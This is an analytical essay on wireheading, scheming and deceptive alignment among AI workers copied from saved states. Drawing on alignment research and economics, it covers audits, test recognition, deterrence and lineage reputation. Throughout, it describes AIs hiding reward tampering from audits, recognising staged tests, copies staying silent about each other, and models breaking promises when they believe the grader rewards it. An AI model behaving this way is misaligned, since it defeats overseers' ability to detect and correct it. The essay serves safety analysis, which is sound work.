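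The AI must also understand that something is selecting it for a particular objective and have some idea what that objective is, though it doesn't need to know who or what is selecting it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an AI that forecasts technology shares might learn about its own situation from the data it reads. A digital bookkeeper might learn this even more easily, by processing the invoices of the firm that audits it. Keeping workers ignorant of the decision about which of them to copy would be difficult in an economy that depends on that decision.

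The third condition is that the AI expects the threat of modification to end. This expectation can be false, since an AI that wrongly believes it will get a chance to defect has the same reason to behave well until then. A worker also needs this expectation if it abstains completely until tampering is safe, but not if it can hide its tampering from the auditors. If the employer audits every shift for ever, the worker gains nothing by waiting, but hidden tampering with a 5 per cent chance of being flagged per shift will last 20 shifts on average.

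The threat also differs between the two cases. Hubinger and colleagues mostly consider a training process that modifies an AI after it has acted, whereas an employer might delete a digital worker, restore it to an earlier state, or leave it running and copy another worker. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote an AI that faces only the threat of never being selected, and point out that this threat disappears as soon as the AI exists. Likewise, a new copy of a digital worker no longer faces the decision about whether to create it, but it still faces decisions about whether to keep it.

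### Which wireheads have a reason to hide

A worker that wants its own reward to stay high may not want to be copied. If the employer doesn't copy it, it keeps running with its tampered reward intact. It therefore has a reason to hide its tampering from an audit that could lead to its deletion, but not from one that only determines which saved states to copy. The table shows what the same reasoning implies for other workers, all of which know how the employer will respond.

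| What the worker cares about | Would it hide to avoid deletion? | To avoid restoration to an untampered state? | To avoid being passed over for copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reward in the present shift | Only if deletion would come during the shift | Only if restoration would come during the shift | No |
| Its own reward for as long as possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reward of all its copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
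| The number of its copies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing, because it tampers out of habit | No | No | No |

A worker that cares only about the present shift has no reason to hide its tampering if the employer responds after the shift, but it does if the employer responds during it. Suppose the shift lasts ten hours, tampering gives a reward of 1 per hour, and honest work gives 0.8. If the employer audits halfway through and immediately restores flagged workers to honest work, an open tamperer with a 90 per cent chance of being flagged expects to lose 0.9, and a hider with a 5 per cent chance expects to lose 0.05. If the employer deletes flagged workers instead, the expected losses are 4.5 and 0.25. Hiding may take effort, but that doesn't lower the worker's reward, because the worker has fixed it at its maximum.

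Redwood Research raises a similar issue about AIs that want high reward within an episode. Such an AI has little time to seize control of its reward if the episode is a short task, but much more if it regards its whole deployment as one episode. An employer would likewise need to know what a worker counts as its current shift, which may not match the schedule.

A worker that cares only about the number of its copies has a reason to hide tampering but little reason to tamper, because tampering puts copies at risk. The worker most likely to tamper and hide it wants high reward for a long time, either for itself or for its whole lineage.

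A wireheading worker may have no plan against anyone, because it already has what it wants. Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptively aligned AI, by contrast, to turn to its own goal once it is safe from modification, and warn that it might make itself safe sooner by exploiting flaws in its software or manipulating its programmers. When the audits stop, a wirehead might carry on as before, or stop working if idleness no longer leads to deletion. If it stopped, the employer would lose output, which is a smaller harm than an attack but could still be serious if many copies stopped on the same day. Hubinger and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a society could become unable to recover from many AI systems failing together.

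A wirehead without a plan might also acquire one. Ring and Orseau argue that a fully wireheaded agent cares only about survival, which would give it a reason to resist anyone who could switch it off. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes another route, in which an AI's short-term motives give way to an ambitious long-term goal while it is working. One copy could pass the goal to others through shared memory, so the goal would need to arise only once.

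### Motivations that get themselves selected

A worker can gain copies by hiding its tampering even if it doesn't want copies. If it hides because it wants to avoid deletion, it passes more audits than a worker that tampers openly, so the employer copies its lineage more often. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises this to the principle that a motivation gains influence over an AI's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets that motivation selected. To apply the model, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects in training and deployment, then ask whether pursuing the motivation would bring about the things that lead to selection. For example, an AI that wants its developers to praise it will usually do things that also get it deployed.

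Workers with very different motivations can therefore be equally successful. Imagine four bookkeepers with the same excellent record. One is a reward-seeker, which wants a high score on its current job. Another is an influence-seeker, which wants to be the worker that employers use, even if its score suffers. A third is a schemer, which wants something it can get only by staying in use, such as long-term power. The fourth has no general aim, only a mixture of narrow motives that happen to produce good scores, such as making columns balance and answering queries politely.

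Mallen and Shlegeris expect an AI with a mixture of narrow motives to do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Whenever the AI knows what would score well but has no existing motive to do it, training strengthens more general motives. But if a developer uses only a few scoring methods, one narrow motive for each may be enough. It is also hard to predict how an AI with such a mixture would behave outside training, and some mixtures would be harmless.

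Developers inspect AIs that score well in training and reject some before deployment, which hurts reward-seekers most. If a developer truthfully offers an AI control over its own reward, a reward-seeker should accept, but influence-seekers and schemers should refuse so that they stay in use. A developer who rejects every AI that accepts will therefore keep influence-seekers and schemers along with honest AIs. Redwood Research warns that training against the test could be even worse, since a reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offer.

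Redwood Research thinks a developer in a race may have only bad options once it sees signs of misalignment. It can deploy the AI anyway, train harder against the signs, or fall behind. An employer who buys saved states can also reject a worker and buy a different one, but this helps only if an honest worker of similar ability is for sale. If every good bookkeeper on sale descends from the same few trained models, the employer faces the same problem as the developer.

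Inspection doesn't favour every schemer either. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that schemers have reasons to endanger their own deployment, for example by copying themselves out of the company's computers or deliberately doing poor safety research. They may also mistake a trap for a real opportunity. A wirehead loses output by pursuing its goal, but once its reward is at the maximum it needs no such opportunities unless somebody threatens it, so it may give itself away less often than a schemer.

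Motives also matter if an employer uses copies to inspect each other. Redwood Research argues that a reward-seeker would probably report a misbehaving copy of itself, because it cares only about the reward for its own inspection. An influence-seeker might keep quiet, since a report could lead the employer to withdraw the whole lineage. A wirehead that cares about its own survival would have the same reason to keep quiet if it expected the employer to punish all the copies for what one did.

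### Carlsmith's arguments and the dispute over counting

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given an AI that has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme. One of his arguments is that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to do well in training, so many different goals could lead to scheming. He also argues that an AI might first acquire a long-term goal as a by-product of learning its tasks, and only later realise that pleasing its trainers would serve that goal. It might also be easier for training to turn an existing goal into a motive for scheming than to replace it with the goal the trainers intended.

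On the other side, Carlsmith argues that scheming may not work. An AI that pretends to share its trainers' goals does so partly to protect its own goals, but continued training might change those anyway. The future rewards might also be too small or uncertain to justify the pretence. And a schemer has to do extra reasoning, which takes time and computation that an AI with simpler motives can use for the task.

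The argument from the number of possible schemers has attracted the most criticism. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks often do well on it. Counting the possibilities therefore doesn't show which ones training will find. Evan Hubinger answered that one should count parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. The likelihood of scheming then depends on how simple it is, which counting goals can't settle.

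Carlsmith's own version of the argument is more modest. He argues that the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because many kinds of schemer would do well in training and nobody has a convincing reason why training would avoid all of them. Belrose and Pope's objection still shows that the number of goals alone can't justify this weight.

None of this applies directly to wireheads, which all share one goal, even if there are many ways to achieve it. For a copying decision, the dispute is about how many of the available saved states contain schemers. That number matters a great deal if the employer copies only one state. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates are schemers, all schemers pass the audits, and half of the honest workers fail. If the employer picks at random among those that pass, there is about a 2 per cent chance that its whole workforce will be schemers.

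Copying weakens an objection to scheming, which is that training might alter an AI's goals however well it behaves. An exact copy has the same goals as the saved state it was made from, so a digital worker can count on good behaviour to preserve its goals as long as the employer copies it without retraining it. Hubinger and colleagues describe something similar late in training, when a goal "crystallises" because the AI's behaviour no longer depends on it, but copying fixes the goal at once.

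The other objection is that copying preserves reasoning that training might remove. A schemer in training always has to please its trainers, so it never uses its reasoning about when to stop. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might fade and leave an AI that seeks selection for its own sake. Copying a saved state does not change it, so a worker that began by working only to keep its tampered reward would still have that motive in its thousandth copy, though a long-lived worker that keeps learning might lose it.

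Copying would still select against the extra reasoning, which is part of c, the output a worker loses to concealment. But this effect might be small. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer can rely on quick habits for most tasks, and a wirehead's reasoning is shorter than a schemer's because it only has to remember that idle workers get deleted. If workers were copied in proportion to output and the reasoning reduced output by 1 per cent, wireheads that reason this way would fall from half the workforce to 1 per cent in about 457 rounds. If it reduced output by 0.1 per cent, this would take about 4,600 rounds, or more than twelve years at one round a day.

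### Whether models follow their grader

Some of these motives can now be measured. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers want. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

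The researchers did this with invented documents, such as style guides, training manuals and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded a certain way of writing code, while another authority wanted the opposite. A second set swapped the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, about 9,000 documents per copy, then compared the code the two copies wrote. They used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better.

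An earlier version of the method, which described only one authority at a time, failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a particular coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. On short programming tasks, the version with two opposed authorities correctly identified which one each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

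The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the documents set the other authorities against each other, so later versions weren't simply more impressionable.

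In a higher-stakes test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while the leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
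|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader wanted the task done, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. Its behavior changed more when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and in that case it became honest. An employer might see the same thing after announcing that its audits look for tampering. Tampering would fall sharply, but the improvement would depend on what the workers believed about the audits.

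Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed tests also made it more attentive to its grader, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. But reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately, as Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simple game-playing program can exploit a flawed score without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker may notice a way to cheat but not use it because it expects the grader to catch the cheating. Meinke, who worked on the July study, thinks that current models have fairly consistently become reward-seekers. A competent reward-seeker behaves well under oversight and badly when it believes that nobody is checking or that the checks are poor.

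These results support one part of the analogy, that ordinary training can produce models whose good behaviour depends on what they believe about inspection. They don't show that the models have long-term goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A wirehead that worked only to avoid deletion could get the same result as either kind of model if it believed that the grader's approval kept it running.

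The models could also game the measurement. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so. The trend also may not be general. When vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, the effect did not appear.

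### From training dynamics to exact copies

The amount or variety of training might explain why one model becomes a reward-seeker and another doesn't. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward in only one kind of task. Reasoning about reward helps in every task, so the more varied the training, the more often it is reinforced. Even if such reasoning is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

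If *Physics of RL* is right about the effect of variety in training, a digital worker trained for hundreds of jobs is more likely to care about its score in general than one trained only to reconcile accounts. More employers would also want to copy the worker trained for many jobs.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which applies even more neatly to copying. Let z be a worker's level of some trait, w the number of copies the employer makes of it, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the difference between the worker's trait and its copies' trait. Then:

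change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

The first term, selection, is positive if workers with more of the trait get more copies, whatever the reason. The second, transmission, covers any difference between workers and their copies. For exact copies, Δz is zero, so only the selection term remains.

One experiment created the same situation inside a language model. The researchers measured 15 features of the model's internal activity at its twelfth layer and trained only the later layers. The same text therefore always produced the same readings, so the average reading could change only if the model wrote different text. The reward depended on correct answers, not on the features. Even so, the features became more or less common over 20 training steps, and a feature's initial association with reward helped predict the direction of the change, but not its size.

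Concealed tampering could spread among exact copies in the same way. In the earlier illustration, hiders had a fitness of 0.92 and untampered workers 0.99. If hiders make up 10 per cent of the workforce, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.92 − 0.99), or −0.0063, and their share falls to about 9.4 per cent in one round. If the hiders are also 10 per cent more productive for unrelated reasons, their fitness is about 1.01, the covariance is positive, and their share rises to about 10.2 per cent.

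The transmission term applies again if workers keep learning and the employer saves their new states. For example, if a worker improves its concealment after an audit, copies made from its next saved state will start with that improvement.

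## What copying changes about testing, deterrence and reputation

A lineage can learn from an audit only if the employer makes later copies from a worker that has been through one. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed a way to test emulations that prevents such learning. An employer starts many copies of one saved state, puts them through psychological tests and staged situations, and observes their software directly. The results show the motives that every copy of that state starts with. If the state passes, the employer makes the working copies from it and deletes each one after a limited time, before experience can change its values.

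Shulman was more interested in loyalty than in wireheading. He expected competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to further shared aims. Employers would also have a commercial reason to use short-lived copies. People work much less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, so an employer that saved a worker at its best and started a fresh copy for each short task might get several times as much work done.

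Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind, so finding and removing differences in values could be expensive. Copies that last only a short time also lose most of what they learn. If some copies stay on and adapt to different jobs, their skills may be hard to merge into one mind, and the best all-round worker may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already adapted humans to loyal teams, so making emulations even more loyal might reduce something else, such as mental agility. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits. But he accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate.

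Hanson doesn't discuss whether a worker could cheat the tests, but his point about specialists affects how much testing adds to the total work. If each test takes an hour, 300 test copies add 0.03 per cent to the hours worked from a saved state that will do a million one-hour jobs, but 30 per cent for a specialist that will do only a thousand. An employer that saves a worker's new skills also creates a new state, which needs testing again.

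### What 300 test copies can reveal

Suppose an audit flags 1 per cent of the test copies of a tampering-prone state. The chance that 300 copies all pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the employer will usually reject the state. But if the audit also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of untampered copies, an employer that rejects states after a single flag would lose about 26 per cent of its good candidates. It can do better by running more copies and tolerating a few flags.

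| Test copies | Flags needed to reject the state | Tampering-prone states that pass | Untampered states rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 5% | 26% |
| 300 | 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1% | 2% |

An employer can test many copies of the same digital worker, and each copy meets the test for the first time. Deleting each copy afterwards ensures that no later copy knows what the test was like. No employer could test a human applicant this way, because the applicant would remember the earlier tests.

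A clean result does not rule out rare tampering. If one in 10,000 copies of a state tampers, the state will pass 300 tests about 97 per cent of the time, even if the audit catches every case. A workforce of a million copies of that state would contain about 100 tamperers. The employer would need to test about 30,000 copies to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the tampering.

These figures also assume that the results are independent, which is doubtful for copies. If the software has no random element, copies that start from the same state and receive the same inputs will do the same thing, so 300 identical tests provide no more information than one. The employer has to vary the situations. Even then, a clue that lets one copy recognise a test will probably let the others recognise it too. If there is an even chance that all the copies can recognise every staged test, a tampering-prone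 state has a 52 per cent chance of passing 300 tests and a 50 per cent chance of passing 3,000. If the worker always recognises tests, testing cannot show whether it is prone to tampering, however many copies the employer uses. Ofria faced a similar limit with his digital organisms, and had to track lineages in the real environment instead.

Copies allow a kind of experiment that is impossible with people. An employer can run two copies through the same morning and change one detail for the second, such as whether an inspector seems to be present. If, over many repetitions, the copies tamper more often when the inspector seems absent, the employer has found conditional tampering. The method works only if at least some of the copies believe that nobody is watching.

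Copying may also make workers easier to inspect. Sellers might refuse a full inspection to protect trade secrets, but Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the inspector could be a digital mind that has full access, reports only whether it found a violation, and then discards its memories. They also suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. An earlier version of a bookkeeper might well notice that the present one no longer minds making mistakes. But if the earlier version was already prone to tampering, it might approve the change.

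### Deterring a copy that may be in a test

Tests that rarely catch a tamperer may still discourage tampering. In Hanson's scenario, emulations agree to be placed occasionally in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation suspects that it is in a simulation, so it behaves especially loyally.

Let t be the chance, as the copy sees it, that an opportunity to tamper is a test. Let d be the chance that a test detects tampering, L the copy's loss if that happens, and b its gain from tampering. If detection happens only in tests, a copy that weighs these against each other will abstain if

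t × d × L > b.

With b = 1, L = 1,000 and d = 0.5, t has to exceed only 0.2 per cent, which an employer could achieve by staging slightly more than one test for every 499 real opportunities. When real opportunities are rare, the employer could easily make t much higher. For example, if a fault unlocks the workers' reward settings ten times a year and the employer stages another 90 such faults, t is 90 per cent.

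A large loss, L, can deter even a copy that is good at recognising tests. If half of all opportunities are tests, and a clue appears in 99 per cent of tests but only 1 per cent of real opportunities, a copy that doesn't see the clue still has a 1 per cent chance of being in a test. If it would lose 1,000 by being caught, it should abstain. If it would lose only 10, it will tamper, because t, the chance that it is in a test, would have to exceed 20 per cent to deter it.

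Emulated people may not respond to small risks in this way. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that governments must reliably detect and punish most offenders to deter crime, whereas the formula implies that a rare but severe penalty can also deter it. A worker that tampers out of habit may not respond to the risk at all.

Deterrence also does not change the worker's disposition. If the employer stops testing, a worker that refrained from tampering only because it feared a test may start, and so may all its copies.

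### Copies that end with the shift

A copy that the employer will delete after its shift has little to lose. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, no amount of testing deters it if L is 2 or less, because t can't exceed 1.

The employer has to respond during the shift to deter a copy that cares about nothing beyond it. With the earlier rewards of 0.8 an hour for honest work and 1 an hour for tampering, such a copy gains 0.2 an hour by tampering. But if a test catches it immediately and the employer deletes it, it loses the 1 an hour it could have had from tampering for the rest of the shift. With d at 0.5, it abstains if t is above 40 per cent, however many hours remain. This threshold is 200 times the one for the copy that stood to lose 1,000.

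Running each worker only briefly also helps, because it leaves less time for tampering to start. If an untampered worker has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting in any given hour, the chance that it will have started is 63 per cent after 1,000 hours, compared with 0.1 per cent after one. Replacing workers often therefore protects against tampering that develops slowly, but not against a readiness to tamper that is already in the saved state.

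Shulman's proposal makes deterrence harder still, because it favours workers that don't mind deletion. Such workers may be easy to find. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their life that they choose not to remember. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threatening to punish individuals would not work on groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves, so the law might have to target the group's goals or its creators.

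An employer could do something similar by threatening to stop using the saved state. A copy that cares about its lineage would then have much to lose, even in the last minute of its shift. But Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, show a weakness in such penalties using the example of a law firm worth 160 and owned equally by two lawyers. A conviction would destroy the firm, and each offence has a 90 per cent chance of leading to one. If only one lawyer breaks the law, that lawyer's expected loss is 72, which is enough to deter an offence that would bring in 30. If the other lawyer is going to break the law anyway, a second offence raises the expected loss by only 7.2, from 72 to 79.2, so the second lawyer will also offend to gain 30.

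The problem could be much worse in a large lineage. If a copy has 1,000 colleagues, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the lineage, the chance that none of them exposes it is about 0.7 per cent. The copy's own behaviour affects the lineage's fate only in that case, so a loss of 1,000 counts for less than 7. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, t must then exceed 30 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent.

Exact copies might reason differently from lawyers, however. If 1,000 copies face the same choice, each might expect the others to decide as it does, and so compare all of them tampering with none of them tampering. Even with t at 0.2 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would be caught if all tampered. Each copy would then weigh a gain of 1 against a 63 per cent chance of losing 1,000, and would abstain.

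Hamdani and Klement recommend fining firms for each offence, or imposing a criminal penalty only when wrongdoing is widespread. An employer could likewise order fewer copies of a lineage for each tamperer it catches, so that every further case still penalizes the lineage.

### A market for saved states

Employers buy copies from sellers who usually know more about the product. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this can stop trade. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer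 than it costs, so nobody sells a car.

A seller of saved states may have years of records that the buyer never sees. Suppose buyers pay $10 more per copy for a state that passes an audit. Removing a readiness to tamper costs the seller $6 per copy, while preparing the worker for the audit costs $1. Both methods produce a pass, so the seller makes more money by preparing the worker. Sellers that remove the readiness may then have to stop doing so or leave the market. Akerlof says that the cost of dishonest trade in general includes the honest business it drives out.

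Guarantees are one of the remedies Akerlof discusses. If the seller has to compensate the buyer for tampering discovered later, and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, removal becomes the cheaper method once the compensation exceeds $50 per copy. If the worker hides well enough to lower the chance to 1 per cent, the compensation has to exceed $500. But if tampering has no effect on output, an employer may see no reason to pay for a guarantee against it.

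Brand names are another remedy, because a disappointed customer can refuse to buy the brand again. A digital worker's lineage could serve as its brand. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copying history, which would let a buyer check a worker's lineage.

### When a lineage polices itself

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), outsiders see each group member's past only imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by what others in the group have done. Some members are always honest. Others always cheat, perhaps because they won't stay long enough to care about their reputation. The rest are opportunists who cheat when they benefit from it. They keep their records clean when the group has a good name, because outsiders will reward a clean record with trust, but they gain little from honesty when the group has a bad name, because outsiders distrust them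 anyway.

Exposing one copy gives a buyer much more information about its lineage than exposing one worker gives about an ordinary group. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a saved state is prone to tampering, and uses the same audit as before, which flags 1 per cent of copies of such a state and 0.1 per cent of others. If the buyer tests one copy and the audit flags it, the buyer should raise its estimate to 53 per cent for every copy. If the audit flags the next copy too, the estimate rises to 92 per cent. Among unrelated workers, one flag would raise the estimate to 53 per cent for the flagged worker and leave it at about 10 per cent for the others.

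The owner of a lineage therefore has a strong reason to prevent exposure, but can do so either by removing tamperers or by hiding them. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, explains when a company will report its employees' crimes. It does so only if it expects a smaller penalty than it would by keeping quiet. Let F be the penalty if the authorities discover the crime themselves, p the chance that they do, and R the penalty if the company reports it. The company gains by reporting if

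R < p × F.

If an owner would lose $10 million in sales should buyers discover tampering in a lineage, and puts the chance of discovery at 20 per cent, reporting it is worthwhile only if doing so costs less than $2 million. If the workers become better at hiding the tampering and the chance of discovery falls to 2 per cent, the limit falls to $200,000, so better concealment makes owners less willing to report. If buyers would abandon the lineage no matter who revealed the tampering, reporting would cost as much as being discovered, and keeping quiet would always be better.

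American law provides some evidence that the size of the discount matters. Under the traditional rule, a company was liable for its employees' crimes even if it had tried to prevent them and reported them itself. Federal sentencing guidelines later reduced the fines for companies that cooperated. Arlen argues that the reductions were too small, especially for large companies whose managers were involved, and cites a finding that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. Buyers who want sellers to report tampering may likewise have to keep buying from those that report it.

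People also seem to respond to whether outsiders already know about wrongdoing. In the first of four studies in *Tribalism can corrupt* (Ashokkumar, Galaif and Swann, 2019), 347 supporters of the main US parties imagined finding evidence of tax fraud by a politician on their own side. Their support for public punishment averaged 4.77 on a seven-point scale when the media had already reported the fraud, and 4.20 when only they knew. When only they knew, they preferred a private reprimand, at 5.03. Across the studies, the effect was stronger in people whose identity was closely tied to the party, and some of these people were willing to consider tampering with the evidence.

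The scenarios were hypothetical and the differences were moderate. Still, Hanson expects emulations to trust copies of the same original more than people today trust their families or identical twins, which could make them more inclined to protect each other. An AI worker need not have this loyalty. The preference for private punishment also suggests that sellers have a third option, withdrawing or repairing a faulty state without telling anyone. Tampering would then become rarer among new copies, but customers who had already bought old ones would not know to check them.

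American police officers rarely testify against each other. In London Business School's *What 'the blue wall of silence' means for police reform*, the economist Jean-Pierre Benoît argues that such cover-ups can eventually defeat their own purpose, because the more uniformly officers defend their colleagues, the weaker each defence is as evidence. A lineage whose copies always vouch for one another would likewise struggle to clear a copy that had done nothing wrong.

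Copies might behave more honestly if they owned shares in the firms that employ them. Hanson expects groups of copies to buy such shares, and thinks this would make them concentrate on being useful instead of gaming the firm's evaluations. As shareholders, they would lose money from tampering that reduces output, which gives them a reason to remove it. They would have no such reason to remove tampering that leaves output unchanged.

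A lineage's good reputation may be hard to restore once lost. Tirole shows that after a single period of widespread cheating, new members can be distrusted even though they have done nothing wrong. They then have little to gain from honesty, so they cheat too, and the distrust persists long after the original offenders have gone. A short campaign against cheating may have no lasting effect. A firm's only way to regain trust may be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers.

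Mass dismissal is expensive for a human firm but might be cheap for a digital one. The employer could delete every copy and start again from a state saved before the trouble began, though buyers would have to believe the earlier state was sound.

### One flaw in every copy

An employer could avoid depending on a single lineage by hiring 1,000 unrelated workers. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, about ten will have one. If the employer instead fills all 1,000 jobs with copies of one worker, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average number of flawed workers is the same, but the copied workforce can fail all at once.

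Someone may also cause such a failure deliberately. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind, find its psychological weaknesses, and use the perfected attack on every other copy. For example, a rival firm that had legally bought one copy could privately discover a message that sets off tampering, then send it to the whole workforce.

The employer can use the same method to find the weakness first. If it has kept a digital worker's saved state and a record of the inputs, it can rerun a strange mistake, changing one thing at a time, to find the cause. This is impossible with a human worker, who can't be returned to the moment before the mistake. The employer can then repair the saved state and use it for every new copy. Bostrom and Shulman add that identical copies provide a lot of data for predicting how others like them will behave.

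Copying also makes thorough testing affordable. Testing 1,000 unrelated workers 300 times each would take 300,000 tests, whereas a workforce of 1,000 copies needs only 300. If a flawed worker shows the flaw in 1 per cent of tests and there are no false alarms, passing all 300 reduces the chance that the whole copied workforce is flawed from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. A copied workforce is therefore likely to be safer than an unrelated one for the same money, provided that tests can reveal the flaw.

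The advantage disappears if the flaw includes an ability to recognise tests. All 300 copies would then pass, and the chance that the whole workforce is flawed would still be 1 per cent. An employer could instead divide the work among three unrelated lineages. The chance that at least one is flawed would rise to about 3 per cent, but the chance that all three are flawed would be one in a million. That last figure is right only if the lineages are unrelated, and workers from different sellers may all descend from the same trained model.
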